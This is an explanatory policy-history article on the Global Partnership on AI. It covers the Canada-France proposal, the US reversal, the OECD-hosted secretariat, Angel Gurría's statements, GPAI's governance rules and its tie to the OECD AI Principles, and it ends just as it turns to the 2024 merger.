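# Angel Gurría, the OECD and the Secretariat of the Global Partnership on AI

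## What is the Global Partnership on AI, and why was its secretariat placed at the OECD?

The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) is an intergovernmental body in which governments work with experts from universities, companies and civil society on the responsible development and use of AI. Canada and France first proposed a similar body in June 2018. Fourteen countries and the European Union founded GPAI on 15 June 2020, with a secretariat at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in Paris. Angel Gurría, a former finance minister of Mexico, was the OECD's Secretary-General at the time. GPAI remained a separate entity until July 2024, when it merged with the OECD's own AI work under the GPAI name.

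### The OECD and its AI Principles

The OECD is an organisation of mostly rich democracies, with 36 members in 2019 and 38 today. Its staff collect statistics and compare national policies, and its members use it to agree on common standards, many of which have no legal force. Under its founding convention, signed in 1960, the organisation's formal acts come from the Council, where every member has a seat. The Secretary-General, who answers to the Council, heads the staff, chairs the Council's meetings of ambassadors, and may submit proposals to it. A Secretary-General can therefore champion a project and offer the organisation's help, but the member governments decide whether the OECD formally takes it on.

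The OECD's standard on AI is its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). According to the document's background note, the Committee on Digital Economy Policy agreed in May 2018 to form an expert group. More than 50 people from government, industry, trade unions, universities and civil society joined the group, which met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee turned the group's output into a draft, approved it in mid-March and sent it to the Council, which adopted it on 22 May 2019.

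The Recommendation opens with five principles, which the OECD addressed to everyone with an active part in building or running AI systems:

- Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being: AI should benefit people and the planet.
- Human-centred values and fairness: those who build or run AI should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, with safeguards such as room for a human to decide.
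- Transparency and explainability: people should know when they are dealing with an AI system, and anyone it harms should be able to challenge the outcome.
- Robustness, security and safety: a system should work properly under normal use and foreseeable misuse, without unreasonable safety risk.
- Accountability: those who build or run AI should answer for its proper functioning.

Five recommendations to governments follow:

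- Invest in AI research and development, and encourage private investment.
- Foster the data, infrastructure and sharing of knowledge on which trustworthy AI depends.
- Shape a policy environment that helps AI systems move from research into use, for instance through controlled trials.
- Build people's skills and prepare for changes in the labour market.
- Co-operate internationally, including through open initiatives that bring in experts from outside government.

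The last of these describes fairly well what GPAI later became, although the Council did not name GPAI or promise it a home.

The OECD's AI principles are not legally binding. The OECD (2019) argued in its press release that this need not matter much, since its earlier non-binding privacy guidelines underlie many privacy laws in the United States, Europe and Asia. Forty-two countries signed up on the first day: the OECD's 36 members and Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. The US government, one of the signatories, praised the agreement. Fiona Alexander (2019), writing for the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency in *U.S. Joins with OECD in Adopting Global AI Principles*, called it the first significant step in a global approach. At Osaka in June 2019, the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies that includes China and Russia, welcomed G20 AI Principles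 drawn from the OECD text.

### From a study group to a partnership

Canada and France had by then spent a year on a project of their own. They first proposed it on 7 June 2018, just before the G7, the club of seven large advanced democracies, met at Charlevoix in Quebec. Some later accounts place the proposal at a "2018 Biarritz summit", but the G7 met in Biarritz in August 2019. In the Government of Canada's *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the ministers Navdeep Bains and Frédérique Vidal called for an "international study group" of government experts, scientists, companies and civil society. They wanted it to work independently, with the support of "a small permanent structure", but did not say where that structure would be based.

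In December 2018, at a G7 conference in Montréal, the study group became the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence. Under the broad mandate published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the panel would write reports and assessments at its members' request and conduct analysis "to guide AI policy development". Its promoters had in mind the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science for governments, though the mandate does not mention it. The mandate names the OECD only as one of several organisations whose work the panel would follow.

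When the G7's digital ministers met in Paris on 15 May 2019, under France's presidency, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom, New Zealand, India and the European Union expressed interest in the panel, according to the G7's *Chair's Summary*. The United States attended the meeting but is not on that list. A day later Bains and Cédric O, France's digital minister, published a draft declaration of shared values and a plan for a steering committee, a secretariat, working groups and a yearly meeting of experts. They expected to launch the panel at Biarritz, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019). Again they named no host for the secretariat. That month the OECD listed the panel, alongside the work of UNESCO and the Council of Europe, as an outside effort for its digital committee to take into account.

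The partnership was not launched at the Biarritz summit. In the G7's *Biarritz Strategy for an Open, Free and Secure Digital Transformation* (2019), dated 26 August, the leaders "acknowledge" a project by then called the Global Partnership on AI, which they credit to Canada and France. Byrd (2020), in *2019 G7 Biarritz Summit Final Compliance Report*, says Trudeau and Macron established the partnership that day, which is more than the leaders' wording supports. In the strategy's next sentence, the leaders welcome "the willingness of the OECD to support our work to advance AI", which is a general offer of help rather than an agreement to host anything.

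Canada and Quebec announced a centre of expertise in Montréal on 6 September. At the end of October, at France's Global Forum on AI for Humanity in Paris, President Emmanuel Macron announced the rest of the structure: a second centre in Paris under Inria, the French national institute for computer science, and a secretariat at the OECD. *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*, a notice from the French chamber of commerce in Singapore (FCC Singapore), describes these announcements. In CNRS Le Journal's *Un forum mondial pour une intelligence artificielle responsable*, an interviewee at the forum confirmed that the climate panel had inspired GPAI but expected GPAI to work differently, with a permanent secretariat that relied on a body such as the OECD.

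The founders' official reason for placing the secretariat at the OECD, given in GPAI's *Joint Statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), was that the link would bring "strong synergies" between GPAI's technical work and the OECD's lead on AI policy. Science|Business' *France and Canada move forward with plans for global AI expert council* (2019) reported that the OECD had surveyed 45 countries in late 2019 for an online database of AI policies. By the launch, the database had material on around 60 countries, and the OECD was offering it for GPAI's use. Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024), a retrospective commentary, says that Canada and France also welcomed the legal and administrative convenience, although they really wanted an independent institution under their own leadership. This fits the structure they chose, in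 which the two national centres supported the experts' projects and the OECD supplied the secretariat.

### Objections, and the American refusal

In December 2018, Eline Chivot criticized the comparison with the climate panel in *French Proposal for an “IPCC of AI”*, arguing that the IPCC's method suits a field with an objective truth to find. Much of what governments dispute about AI cannot be settled by a literature review, such as how much economic disruption a country will accept for the sake of technical progress. Chivot also thought that Europe already had enough such initiatives and that France would do better to push for investment and joint research. The first point is stronger, because a panel can report what is known about AI's effects on jobs, but its members may read the same report and still want different laws.

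The *Nature* editorial *International AI ethics panel must be independent* (2019) supported the panel and asked governments to shield it from undue influence.

Japan's government had expressed interest in May 2019, but in November Koichi Akaishi, the vice minister for innovation policy, told Science|Business that Japan was not taking part in the negotiations because the idea was "not so clear for us at the moment". He wondered whether UNESCO, with its 193 member governments, might be more suitable.

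The American objections carried the most weight, because so many of the largest AI companies were American. Michael Kratsios, the chief technology officer of the United States, later said in Fox News' *US technology chief warns China twisting AI to target critics* that the administration had found the project "overly focused on regulation" and not focused enough on research and commercialisation. White House officials also feared damage to American technology firms, according to The Next Web's *US joins G7 AI alliance to counter China’s influence* (2020), even though the body would have no power over private companies. Bloomberg's *U.S. Will Join G-7 AI Pact, Citing Threat From China* (2020) gives another reason, which is the most relevant to the choice of host. The United States had refused to join partly out of concern that the new group would conflict with the OECD's framework.

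### Why Washington changed its mind

The reversal came in the last week of May 2020, when the United States held the G7 presidency and Kratsios was about to co-chair a meeting of science and technology ministers. Kratsios gave two main reasons.

One was that the project had changed. Kratsios told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Daily Excelsior as *US joins G7 artificial intelligence group to counter China*, that the Americans had taken pains to establish that GPAI "would not be a standard-setting or policy-making body". The documents partly support this. The panel of December 2018 was meant to guide AI policy, whereas the partnership of June 2020 was meant to "bridge the gap between theory and practice" through research and applied projects. The themes had also changed. The 2018 mandate gave eight examples, including privacy, trust, and governance and laws, but none concerned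 commercial use, while one of GPAI's four working groups dealt with innovation and commercialisation. That group was already planned by November 2019, so if it was a concession to Washington, the French and Canadians made it well before the Americans joined.

The other reason was China. In a *Wall Street Journal* opinion article, which the White House excerpted as *Artificial Intelligence Can Serve Democracy* (2020), Kratsios accused the Chinese Communist Party of using AI to find and punish critics of its response to the pandemic. He presented GPAI as a chance for democracies to shape the technology first. He told Bloomberg that the administration was generally sceptical of multilateral agreements but that this one mattered as a check on China. Cédric O had made a similar argument to the Americans, warning that their absence would help Beijing.

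Kratsios went further with Fox News, saying that China would not be able to join because it did not meet the standards of the partnership's principles. This is a little awkward, because China belongs to the G20, whose leaders had welcomed principles drawn from the same OECD text a year before. Agreeing to the principles would evidently not be enough, and the existing members would judge who lived up to them. It is hard to know how much the China argument influenced the negotiators and how much it helped justify the result at home, since the administration disliked multilateral bodies and needed a good reason to join one.

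There is a reasonable case that the choice of the OECD helped to bring the United States in. Washington had worried about a clash with the OECD's framework, which was unlikely if GPAI sat at the OECD and took the OECD Recommendation as its reference. According to Brookings, the United States itself supported the hosting so that GPAI would coordinate closely with the OECD's AI work, and suggested the OECD Principles as GPAI's foundation.

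Even if the United States supported placing the secretariat at the OECD, it did not necessarily join for that reason. Macron had announced the OECD secretariat in October 2019, and the Americans stayed out for another seven months. In the interviews of May 2020, Kratsios talked about the scope, the principles and China, but is not recorded as mentioning the secretariat. The Brookings commentary, written four years later, is also unreliable on dates. It puts the Canadian and French G7 presidencies a year too early, and it attributes the change of name to American membership, saying that the Trump administration wanted no association with the climate panel. The new name was in the Biarritz text nine months before the United States joined, though American pressure during the negotiations could still explain it. The OECD Principles, which the United States had already signed, probably made joining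 easier, but no source shows that the location of the secretariat did.

### The launch

On 28 May 2020 the G7's science and technology ministers declared their intention to launch the partnership, in a statement mostly about COVID-19. G7 (2020) credits the idea to the Canadian and French presidencies. Several news reports, including Global Government Forum's *US abandons boycott of global AI partnership* (2020), treated the declaration as the launch, but the founding statement is dated 15 June.

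The fifteen founding members were the G7 countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States), Australia, India, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore, Slovenia, South Korea and the European Union. They committed to supporting AI in line with human rights and democratic values "as elaborated in the OECD Recommendation on AI". This tie to the Recommendation was new for India and Singapore, which were not OECD members and were not among the 42 countries that signed it in May 2019.

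The experts would work in four groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. Montréal was responsible for the first two and Paris for the others, and all four would look at how AI could help fight the pandemic. Science|Business reported that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, would co-chair the group on responsible AI. In a footnote to their statement, the founders noted that the process of establishing the secretariat at the OECD was still "in its final stages", so the OECD's role was less settled than the announcements suggested.

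## What did Angel Gurría say and do about GPAI?

Angel Gurría had been Mexico's foreign minister and its finance minister before he became Secretary-General of the OECD in 2006. He stayed until 1 June 2021, so he held the post when Canada and France first proposed an international body on AI, when the founders launched GPAI, and for almost all of its first year.

### His view of AI

Gurría was giving speeches about AI before Canada and France made their proposal. In April 2018, six weeks earlier, he accepted a prize at Harvard for his leadership on AI. In his speech, which the organisers published in Boston Global Forum's *World Leader in AIWS Award 2018* (2018), he said that the OECD was leading an international effort to discuss guidelines for AI and planned to open an observatory on AI policy early in 2019. He also quoted Stephen Hawking on AI as "the best or the worst thing ever to happen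 to humanity". He concluded only that everyone wanted to get AI right and that the OECD would go on promoting co-operation.

He said more about the dangers on 25 February 2019 at the Mobile World Congress, a trade fair in Barcelona. The OECD published the prepared text as *Remarks by Angel Gurría* (2019). One heading is "The OECD is defining the rules of the game". Just above it, Gurría says more modestly that the OECD should "help countries define the rules of the game", which is closer to what an organisation can do with a non-binding text.

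He cited estimates that 14% of jobs in OECD countries were at high risk of automation over the next 10 to 20 years, and that another 32% could change significantly. He added, "This is half the labour force!" The total is 46%, but more than two-thirds of those jobs would change without disappearing, so his remark made the threat sound worse than it was in the estimates. He also warned of "automatised discrimination" in hiring, lending and criminal justice, where AI systems could carry over existing biases about gender and race. He listed privacy, security and the safety of autonomous systems too, but did not explain what might go wrong with these systems.

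When governments adopted the OECD AI Principles that May, Gurría said in an OECD statement that it was up to them to make sure that AI systems respected "our values and laws". A month later he told the G20 leaders at Osaka, "You are affirming that the AI we want is centred on people" (OECD, 2019). He also mentioned democratic values, transparency, safety and accountability. Those leaders included China's and Russia's, although neither country had signed the OECD's own text. In his foreword to the OECD's 2019 book *Artificial Intelligence in Society*, he raised further concerns, including inequality, climate change, the market power of a few firms and the digital divide.

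His address at London Business School on 9 September 2019 best shows how these concerns fitted together. In an article adapted from it, *Setting course for a human-centred AI*, Gurría called trust the "one critical ingredient" for realising AI's potential. He thought AI could raise productivity and help with health, education and the environment, but only if it served people and they could trust it, so he presented ethics largely as a condition of getting these benefits.

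He was most specific about inequality. According to London Business School, he pointed out that low-skilled workers were especially vulnerable to automation but 40% less likely than high-skilled workers to take part in adult learning, so the gap between them would grow unless governments acted. The richest tenth of people in OECD countries already earned ten times as much as the poorest tenth, up from seven times a generation earlier. He said of new technology, "The poorer a country is, the more we should insist on using it", and gave the example of drones that carry medical supplies to places cut off by the monsoon.

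In these texts, Gurría never raises the possibility that people could lose control of advanced AI systems. He comes nearest when he quotes Hawking, but he does not say what the worst thing might be. In another set of *Remarks by Angel Gurría* (2019), for an OECD summit on digital policy in March, he said that people should be "empowered by digital technologies, not controlled or impoverished by them". He was talking about digital technology in general, and he probably meant control by companies or governments, since elsewhere in the speech he worried about breaches of privacy, powerful firms and weakened democratic institutions.

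At London Business School, Gurría called AI "just technology, a tool", whose effects depend on what people do with it. Anyone who sees AI this way will naturally worry more about bias, misuse and unequal access than about how the systems themselves behave. The remark does not show that he had considered loss of control and dismissed it. He was talking to general audiences about current policy, and in the foreword he described the book's subject as AI "in the present and near term".

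He hardly mentioned GPAI when he discussed AI in 2019 either. In Barcelona he went through several countries' AI strategies and mentioned proposals from Telefónica and Google, but left out the panel that Canada and France had announced less than three months earlier. In the foreword he promised that the OECD would move "from principles to action" through its own online hub, the AI Policy Observatory. He pointed to the Observatory again in the September article, two weeks after the G7 leaders had acknowledged GPAI by name at Biarritz.

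### The offer at Biarritz

The best evidence that Gurría contributed personally comes from that summit. The OECD announced that he would attend on 25 and 26 August 2019, and the G7 leaders' digital strategy lists the OECD's Secretary-General among the participants in the discussion. On 26 August he said that the OECD was ready to help "make the AI Partnership a reality" and would adapt to whatever arrangements the G7 and its partners chose. The OECD published this remark in its list of his speeches.

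In the strategy they issued the same day, the leaders welcomed the OECD's willingness to help. Gurría had therefore expressed this willingness himself, in public and in front of the people who would decide. Two months later Macron announced that the OECD would host the secretariat.

Gurría did not mention a secretariat, and he left the terms entirely to the governments. Officials usually negotiate a summit text well before the leaders arrive, so the G7 governments probably knew of the OECD's offer before he spoke. It is not known whether Gurría thought of the offer, his staff suggested it or the French asked for it. In Biarritz he also offered the OECD's help on climate change and argued for growth that would reduce inequality.

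### The statement of 15 June 2020

Gurría's main statement about GPAI is three sentences long. The OECD (2020) included it in the press release for the launch.

He began with the pandemic, which the founders had asked GPAI's experts to look at first. He said AI could speed up the world's response to Covid-19 and other global problems, as long as people developed and used it "with trust, transparency and accountability". This condition comes from his earlier speeches. Trust was his theme at London Business School, and transparency and accountability are among the OECD AI Principles. He did not mention jobs, discrimination or any other specific risk.

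The second sentence describes GPAI as "an initiative grounded in the OECD AI Principles" and its launch as a step towards this responsible use of AI. This is a fair description of the founding statement, which refers to the OECD Recommendation, but it is less accurate as history. Canada and France made their first proposal eleven months before the OECD countries adopted the Principles, and they built most of the structure without reference to them. Gurría did not name either country, though the press release containing his statement credits them.

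He ended by looking forward to "powerful synergies" between GPAI's scientific work and the OECD's "AI policy leadership". GPAI's founding members issued a joint statement the same day that referred to "strong synergies" and the OECD's "international AI policy leadership". The wording is so close that the drafters must have shared a text or copied from one another. Gurría's sentence is therefore good evidence of the agreed case for hosting the Secretariat at the OECD, but weak evidence of his own view. It also implies that GPAI's experts would do the science and the OECD would keep the policy work.

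### What the OECD hoped to gain

OECD staff made a longer argument in *The Global Partnership on AI takes off*, an article for the organisation's AI website. They called hosting the secretariat "a natural next step" after the Principles, the Observatory and the OECD's own network of AI experts. They expected GPAI's pilot projects and experiments to give the OECD better evidence for its policy analysis, and the OECD's data and expertise to inform GPAI's discussions.

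They also had a reason that Gurría left out of his statement. A country that joined GPAI committed itself to the values in the OECD AI Principles, so the partnership would "extend the reach and impact of the Principles, beyond current Adherents". Adherents are countries that have formally committed themselves to an OECD Recommendation, and there were 44 by then, 37 of them OECD members. India and Singapore, for example, were not adherents but accepted the values by helping to found GPAI. Their commitment was looser than formal adherence, but the OECD obtained it with very little effort.

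The article carried the usual disclaimer that it did not necessarily represent the OECD's official views, but the OECD was almost as frank on this point in its official press release. It said that hosting would strengthen its ability "to disseminate and implement its standards" and to spread its analysis of subjects such as data governance and the future of work.

This was a sensible ambition for the OECD, since the influence of a non-binding standard depends on how many governments use it. The arrangement may not have been as good for GPAI. Canada and France wanted a body with its own experts and projects, and the more the OECD treated GPAI as a channel for its own Principles, the harder it would be for GPAI to develop an independent voice. Gurría and his staff did not discuss this publicly at the launch.

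### Who did the work

The OECD hosted the secretariat under a memorandum of understanding with Canada and France, which according to GPAI (2024) was due to end in December 2023. It is unclear who signed it for the OECD, and when. Gurría is the most likely signatory, since he headed the staff and represented the organisation in dealings with governments. The three parties probably completed it in the second half of 2020. On 15 June the OECD still expected to finalise the arrangements "in the coming days", and by early December the secretariat was at work.

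The OECD's member governments had to accept the arrangement in the Council, but it is not known when they did so or whether Gurría put the proposal to them himself. A Secretary-General is allowed to do this, but the OECD noted that the proposal for the Principles had come from the Committee on Digital Economy Policy.

The Directorate for Science, Technology and Innovation, which Andrew Wyckoff headed, supported that committee and did most of the OECD's daily work on AI policy. At Harvard, Gurría thanked "the dedicated team" that had advanced the subject at the OECD. The prize is weak evidence of his part in GPAI, because he received it before Canada and France had proposed anything and because people who give awards tend to credit the head of an organisation with everything it does.

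Outside the OECD, the French and Canadian governments did the diplomacy. The French text that FCC Singapore reposted at the launch describes GPAI as the result of "two years of work by the French digital diplomacy and Canadian partners". Canada hosted GPAI's first summit online in December 2020. In his speech there, *Remarks by President of France Emmanuel Macron* (2020), Macron thanked the OECD and the secretariat for their "operational support", and a separate task force for spending the year setting up the organisation. He did not mention Gurría. *Remarks by Prime Minister of Canada Justin Trudeau* (2020) gives a history of GPAI that begins at Charlevoix in 2018 and includes neither Gurría nor the OECD.

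Political leaders like to thank one another on such occasions, so their silence about an official is not strong evidence. Gurría's diary is slightly stronger evidence. The OECD listed ten of his engagements between 24 November and 7 December 2020, and GPAI's summit on 3 and 4 December is not among them. During that period he sent a video message for the anniversary of Slovakia's accession to the OECD and spoke at a conference on Lebanon that Macron organised. He could easily have recorded a short message for GPAI too, since its secretariat worked in his own building. The list may be incomplete, but it suggests that he did not treat GPAI as a priority once it existed.

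Gurría was still interested in AI. The OECD recorded that he spoke on 1 February 2021 at its *International conference on AI in Work, Innovation, Productivity and Skills*, which dealt with the aspect of AI he had talked about most.

The Secretary-General's report to ministers for 2021 covers the OECD's achievements in 2020, the year GPAI launched. Its abstract puts the main emphasis on the pandemic and the recovery, followed by health, employment, inequalities, tax, education and the environment (OECD, 2021). It mentions neither AI nor GPAI. However, an abstract has room for only a few subjects, and the report also deals with the secretariats of bodies in the wider "OECD family", where GPAI would belong. The omission shows at most that the OECD did not count GPAI among its headline achievements that year.

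### The handover to Cormann

The OECD published that report on 31 May 2021, the day before Gurría left. The member governments had appointed Mathias Cormann, Australia's finance minister from 2013 to 2020, to succeed him for a five-year term, according to Scoop's *Mathias Cormann Takes Office As OECD Secretary-General* (2021). In *Introductory Remarks by Mathias Cormann* (2021), Cormann praised Gurría for expanding the OECD's membership and strengthening its ties with other international organisations.

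Gurría left two weeks before the first anniversary of GPAI's launch. Cormann was therefore Secretary-General for most of the time that the OECD hosted the secretariat, including 2023, when GPAI's members negotiated over a replacement for the memorandum.

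## How did the hosted secretariat work, and how was GPAI tied to the OECD AI Principles?

GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022) is the fullest description of how the OECD secretariat and the rest of GPAI were supposed to work. Member governments revised it in Tokyo on 22 November 2022, more than two years after the partnership began. Joining GPAI created no legally binding obligations, so the arrangement depended on countries' willingness to follow it.

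### Governments, experts and the committee between them

Governments made the main decisions through the GPAI Council, which met in two formats. Ministers or their deputies met once a year as the Ministerial Council to admit new members and approve the themes for the experts' work. Officials met three times a year as the Executive Council to appoint the experts, approve projects and agree the budget. Members voted only if one of them objected to a proposal, in which case most decisions needed a two-thirds majority. One country chaired the Council for a year, with help from the previous chair and the next one, and usually hosted the annual summit.

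The experts formed the Multistakeholder Expert Group, which had 150 members in 2023, according to GPAI's *Multistakeholder Expert Group Annual Report* (2023). Of these, 56% came from science, 21% from industry and only 2% from trade unions. Each country could nominate up to three experts, and others could apply directly. Members served unpaid three-year terms, as individuals, in the four working groups the founders had chosen. GPAI's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021) lists an expected commitment of six to eight hours a month, which leaves little time for original research.

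Governments and experts each had six seats on the Steering Committee. The government seats went to the three Council chairs, two other countries and one emerging or developing country. The expert seats went to the chair of the expert group and one person each from science, industry, civil society, trade unions and international organisations. Decisions needed a two-thirds majority, so neither side could pass one without votes from the other.

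Most of this structure was in place from the start. The organisation chart in GPAI's *General Introduction*, a presentation from November 2020, already shows a Council, a Steering Committee, an experts' plenary and the four working groups. Later changes gave governments somewhat more control. In 2021, governments had five seats on the Steering Committee and experts had six, and the committee assessed the countries that applied to join. By the end of 2022, governments and experts had equal numbers of seats, and the Executive Council assessed applicants, although it still had to consider the committee's views.

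### What the secretariat did

The secretariat at the OECD worked for the Council and the Steering Committee, while the Expert Support Centres in Montréal and Paris, originally called Centres of Expertise, worked for the experts. The secretariat ran the elections for the next Council chair and for the government seats that did not belong to a chair. The centres ran the elections for the chair of the expert group and the experts' seats.

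Alan Paic headed the secretariat in 2023. Its staff planned the governments' meetings, wrote background papers on countries that wanted to join, kept the official correspondence and managed the secretariat's budget. They also reported to the Council on AI policy in different countries. They were to keep the OECD's digital policy committee and its working party on AI governance informed about "the scope and direction" of GPAI's projects, and to look for ways the two organisations' work could support each other.

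The main restriction on the secretariat was that it could co-ordinate administrative matters across GPAI but not "any technical or substantive aspects" of the experts' work. Paic's staff could therefore arrange the meeting at which governments discussed a report on AI in the workplace, and write the minutes, but it was not their job to improve the report. There was a reasonable case for this, since it protected the experts from interference by the OECD. But it also meant that the people best placed to connect GPAI's research with OECD policy took no part in that research.

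The secretariat's funding was uncertain. Members were supposed to pay for it in equal shares, so Slovenia's share equalled that of the United States, but contributions were formally voluntary and the Executive Council could allow exceptions. Under the 2021 guidance, which doesn't mention equal shares, contributions are voluntary and countries can lend staff to the OECD. According to Brookings, GPAI had attracted members by letting them expect to pay little or contribute in kind. The uncertain budget led to frequent staff changes and slowed the partnership's early progress.

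The experts' projects had separate funding. At the launch, Canada committed up to C$15 million over five years, Science|Business reported in *Global artificial intelligence research council launches*. In 2023, Canada and France still provided the basic funding for projects. That October, Paic told the UN's Internet Governance Forum about a planned common pool to which every member could contribute (transcript in Digital Watch's *GPAI*, 2023). GPAI needed a pool because, as Brookings explains, it is nearly impossible for one government to fund another government's research centre.

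### One project from proposal to publication

The Social Media Governance project is an example of how work passed between these bodies. It began in the first round of GPAI projects in 2020, according to the OECD's *Social Media Governance project* (2025). Its original subject was recommender systems, the software that chooses what people see next on social media. The experts wanted companies to study whether these systems draw users towards terrorist and violent extremist material, and to publish the results without exposing personal data or trade secrets.

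Under the 2022 rules, the responsible AI working group sent its proposals to the Steering Committee each year. After consulting the experts about any changes, the committee combined the proposals from all four groups into a work plan and sent it to the Executive Council for approval. The secretariat prepared the papers for both bodies.

Once the Executive Council had approved a project, the working group chose at least three of its members to lead it. They did the research with help from the centre in Montréal, which could hire contractors and accept outside money. A single country could block any significant outside funding or partnership the centre arranged.

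The project leads sent working drafts or progress reports to the Steering Committee and the Executive Council for comment, but only the leads had to approve the final text. The full expert group reviewed it before it went to the Council, where ministers could discuss it. Governments therefore controlled which projects started and could comment on the drafts, but had no formal veto over the conclusions.

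After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the project's experts took up the related problem of how people could tell whether a machine had written what they were reading. In *State-of-the-art Foundation AI Models Should be Accompanied by Detection Mechanisms*, Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2023) proposed that companies should have to provide a reliable way to detect the output of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, before releasing them to the public. Inma Martinez, who chaired the expert group, said that individuals and social media platforms could then check suspicious content.

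### How the Principles bound GPAI's members

A country applied to GPAI by sending the secretariat a letter of intent and confirming that it endorsed the values in the OECD Recommendation on AI. It could do this by adhering to the Recommendation or, without adhering, by accepting Annex A of GPAI's terms, which copies the Recommendation's five principles and five recommendations to governments word for word. The governments also considered what the applicant had done to promote responsible AI and how much AI expertise its region had.

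This served the OECD's aim of spreading its Principles beyond their existing adherents. Every GPAI member had taken one of the two routes by June 2024, according to GPAI (2024).

Members could also lose their place. The Steering Committee or the Executive Council could vote by simple majority to review whether a country was acting consistently with the shared values. The country could submit information in its defence, which went into a written report. If two-thirds of the Ministerial Council then found that the country had failed to meet its commitments, its membership ended, although it could apply again. The OECD had no vote on this, even though the values came from its own text. The sanction was strong for a partnership without binding obligations, but it depended on governments being willing to use it against one another.

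GPAI was also tied to the Principles by its remit, which was to concentrate on applying AI and putting the Principles into practice, "rather than on developing high-level AI norms or policy", and to stay out of national defence. This remit was close to what the United States had wanted when it joined.

One practical result was an online portal where small and medium-sized companies could find AI tools suited to their needs and local firms that supplied them. By October 2023 GPAI was testing it in Singapore, France, Germany and Poland. The portal's connection with the Principles was fairly loose, since governments could have built a similar portal to promote AI without shared principles.

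The limit on policy work was harder to apply. Under the rules, working groups could make "practical recommendations" about the use of AI, and ministers could issue recommendations based on the groups' work. It is hard to tell whether these rules allowed a proposal to forbid the release of models without detectors, because it would put the OECD's transparency principle into practice but is also a proposal for regulation.

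### Separate from the OECD

Every GPAI publication had to carry a disclaimer stating that GPAI was a separate entity from the OECD and that the publication's opinions were not those of the OECD or its members. The disclaimers in the experts' annual reports went further, with the 2023 edition adding that the views were the experts' own and did not necessarily reflect those of their employers, GPAI or GPAI's members. This gave the experts more freedom to speak, but no government or organisation had to endorse their recommendations.

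The OECD was nevertheless present almost everywhere in GPAI. It was a permanent observer, so its secretariat could attend and speak at meetings of all GPAI's bodies, but not vote. OECD member countries could together send one rapporteur to the Steering Committee. GPAI also invited the OECD to take part in each working group, so that the experts would know about the OECD's projects and avoid repeating them. Some experts already knew about these projects because they also belonged to the OECD's own network of AI experts, as GPAI mentioned on its website.

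This meant that the OECD's AI policy staff, as observers, could offer opinions on the substance of GPAI's work, while the OECD staff who served GPAI full-time were supposed to stay out of it. In 2024 the GPAI secretariat listed "two separate but overlapping Secretariats" among the disadvantages of the hosted model.

The arrangement produced at least one example of the synergy that Gurría and the founders had promised at the launch. In 2022 the experts working on AI and the environment wrote a report with the OECD on how to measure the environmental effects of AI computing. The subject suited the partnership well because it required technical knowledge and the OECD has long experience of comparing countries' statistics.

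Co-operation between GPAI and the OECD depended on people choosing a joint project. The formal links were mostly briefings and invitations to meetings, and neither organisation had to use the other's work or follow its advice. The rules were better suited to preventing duplication than to producing joint work, though they did not always prevent it.

### How well did GPAI work?

The harshest assessment is a Brookings commentary, which describes "a dearth of useful outputs" and attributes it mainly to confusion about GPAI's mission. Many experts had joined expecting to help make AI policy, but the United States and some large European countries insisted that governments would do that elsewhere and that GPAI should supply practical tools. The Canadian and French centres also oversaw all the substantive work, so other countries felt little ownership of it.

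Andrew Wyckoff, the commentary's listed author, had overseen most of the OECD's work on AI, so he was not a neutral judge of a body that Canada and France had wanted to run themselves. His comparison strongly favours the OECD. He credits its own expert network with a definition of AI, a scheme for classifying AI systems and work on tracking AI incidents, all while GPAI was struggling.

Still, the experts' own reports support part of his account. Joanna Shields, who chaired the expert group until late 2022, wrote in her foreword to GPAI's *Multistakeholder Experts Group Plenary Annual Report* for that year that GPAI's role was to "uphold global accountability and set the standards" for using AI. Michael Kratsios had ruled out that role in 2020. The experts also suggested that governments consider a formal framework for regulating AI, but they mainly asked for a stronger relationship with the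 governments they were supposed to advise.

That relationship was slow to develop. In September 2023, more than three years after the launch, the Montréal centre hosted GPAI's first innovation workshop, at which 80 people from 18 countries produced 44 proposals. Martinez said afterwards that everyone felt governments and experts were working together for two days in the same room "for the first time". The organisers cancelled a planned session on climate change, one of GPAI's four priorities, because too few people were interested. Yoichi Iida, a Japanese official who co-chaired the Steering Committee, said that GPAI had struggled to get its message to the rest of the world.

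"Dearth" may be too strong a word for the amount of work, since the expert group reported delivering 18 projects in 2023. It is harder to establish whether the work was useful. The experts' 2022 report defined a project's impact as what it had delivered and how it contributed to GPAI's priorities and the UN's development goals, so a project could have an impact even if nobody outside GPAI used its results. The social media project, for example, was credited with promoting pilot studies in two international forums against online extremism, but its experts were still campaigning for companies to carry out the full studies they had proposed.

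There is better evidence that the proposal on detectors had influence. Martinez said in October 2023 that the experts had presented it to the European Parliament and the US Congress, and that the Europeans were incorporating it into their AI Act. The final Act does require companies to mark AI-generated content so that others can detect it. *The Problems with “General Purpose AI Detectability”* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) describes the EU's later code of practice as the "first concrete articulation" of this rule. However, Martinez had an interest in presenting GPAI as influential, and many others were calling for labels and watermarks in 2023. The experts probably helped make the case for detection, but it is impossible to say how much difference they made.

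GPAI did better at attracting governments. Its membership grew from 15 to 29, including Argentina, Brazil and Senegal, which even Brookings calls an impressive diplomatic achievement. An article published by CIRSD, a think tank, says GPAI has perhaps "the strongest state-level support" of any international AI organisation. In May 2023 the G7 leaders asked GPAI to run practical projects for the Hiroshima Process, their joint effort on advanced AI, and gave the OECD a part in it too.

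## Why was GPAI merged with the OECD's AI work in 2024, and what changed?

The memorandum under which the OECD hosted GPAI's secretariat for Canada and France was due to end in December 2023. GPAI's members negotiated that year over a new one but failed to agree. In a June 2024 concept note for member governments, the GPAI secretariat described what followed, but said of the talks only that they "did not conclude successfully".

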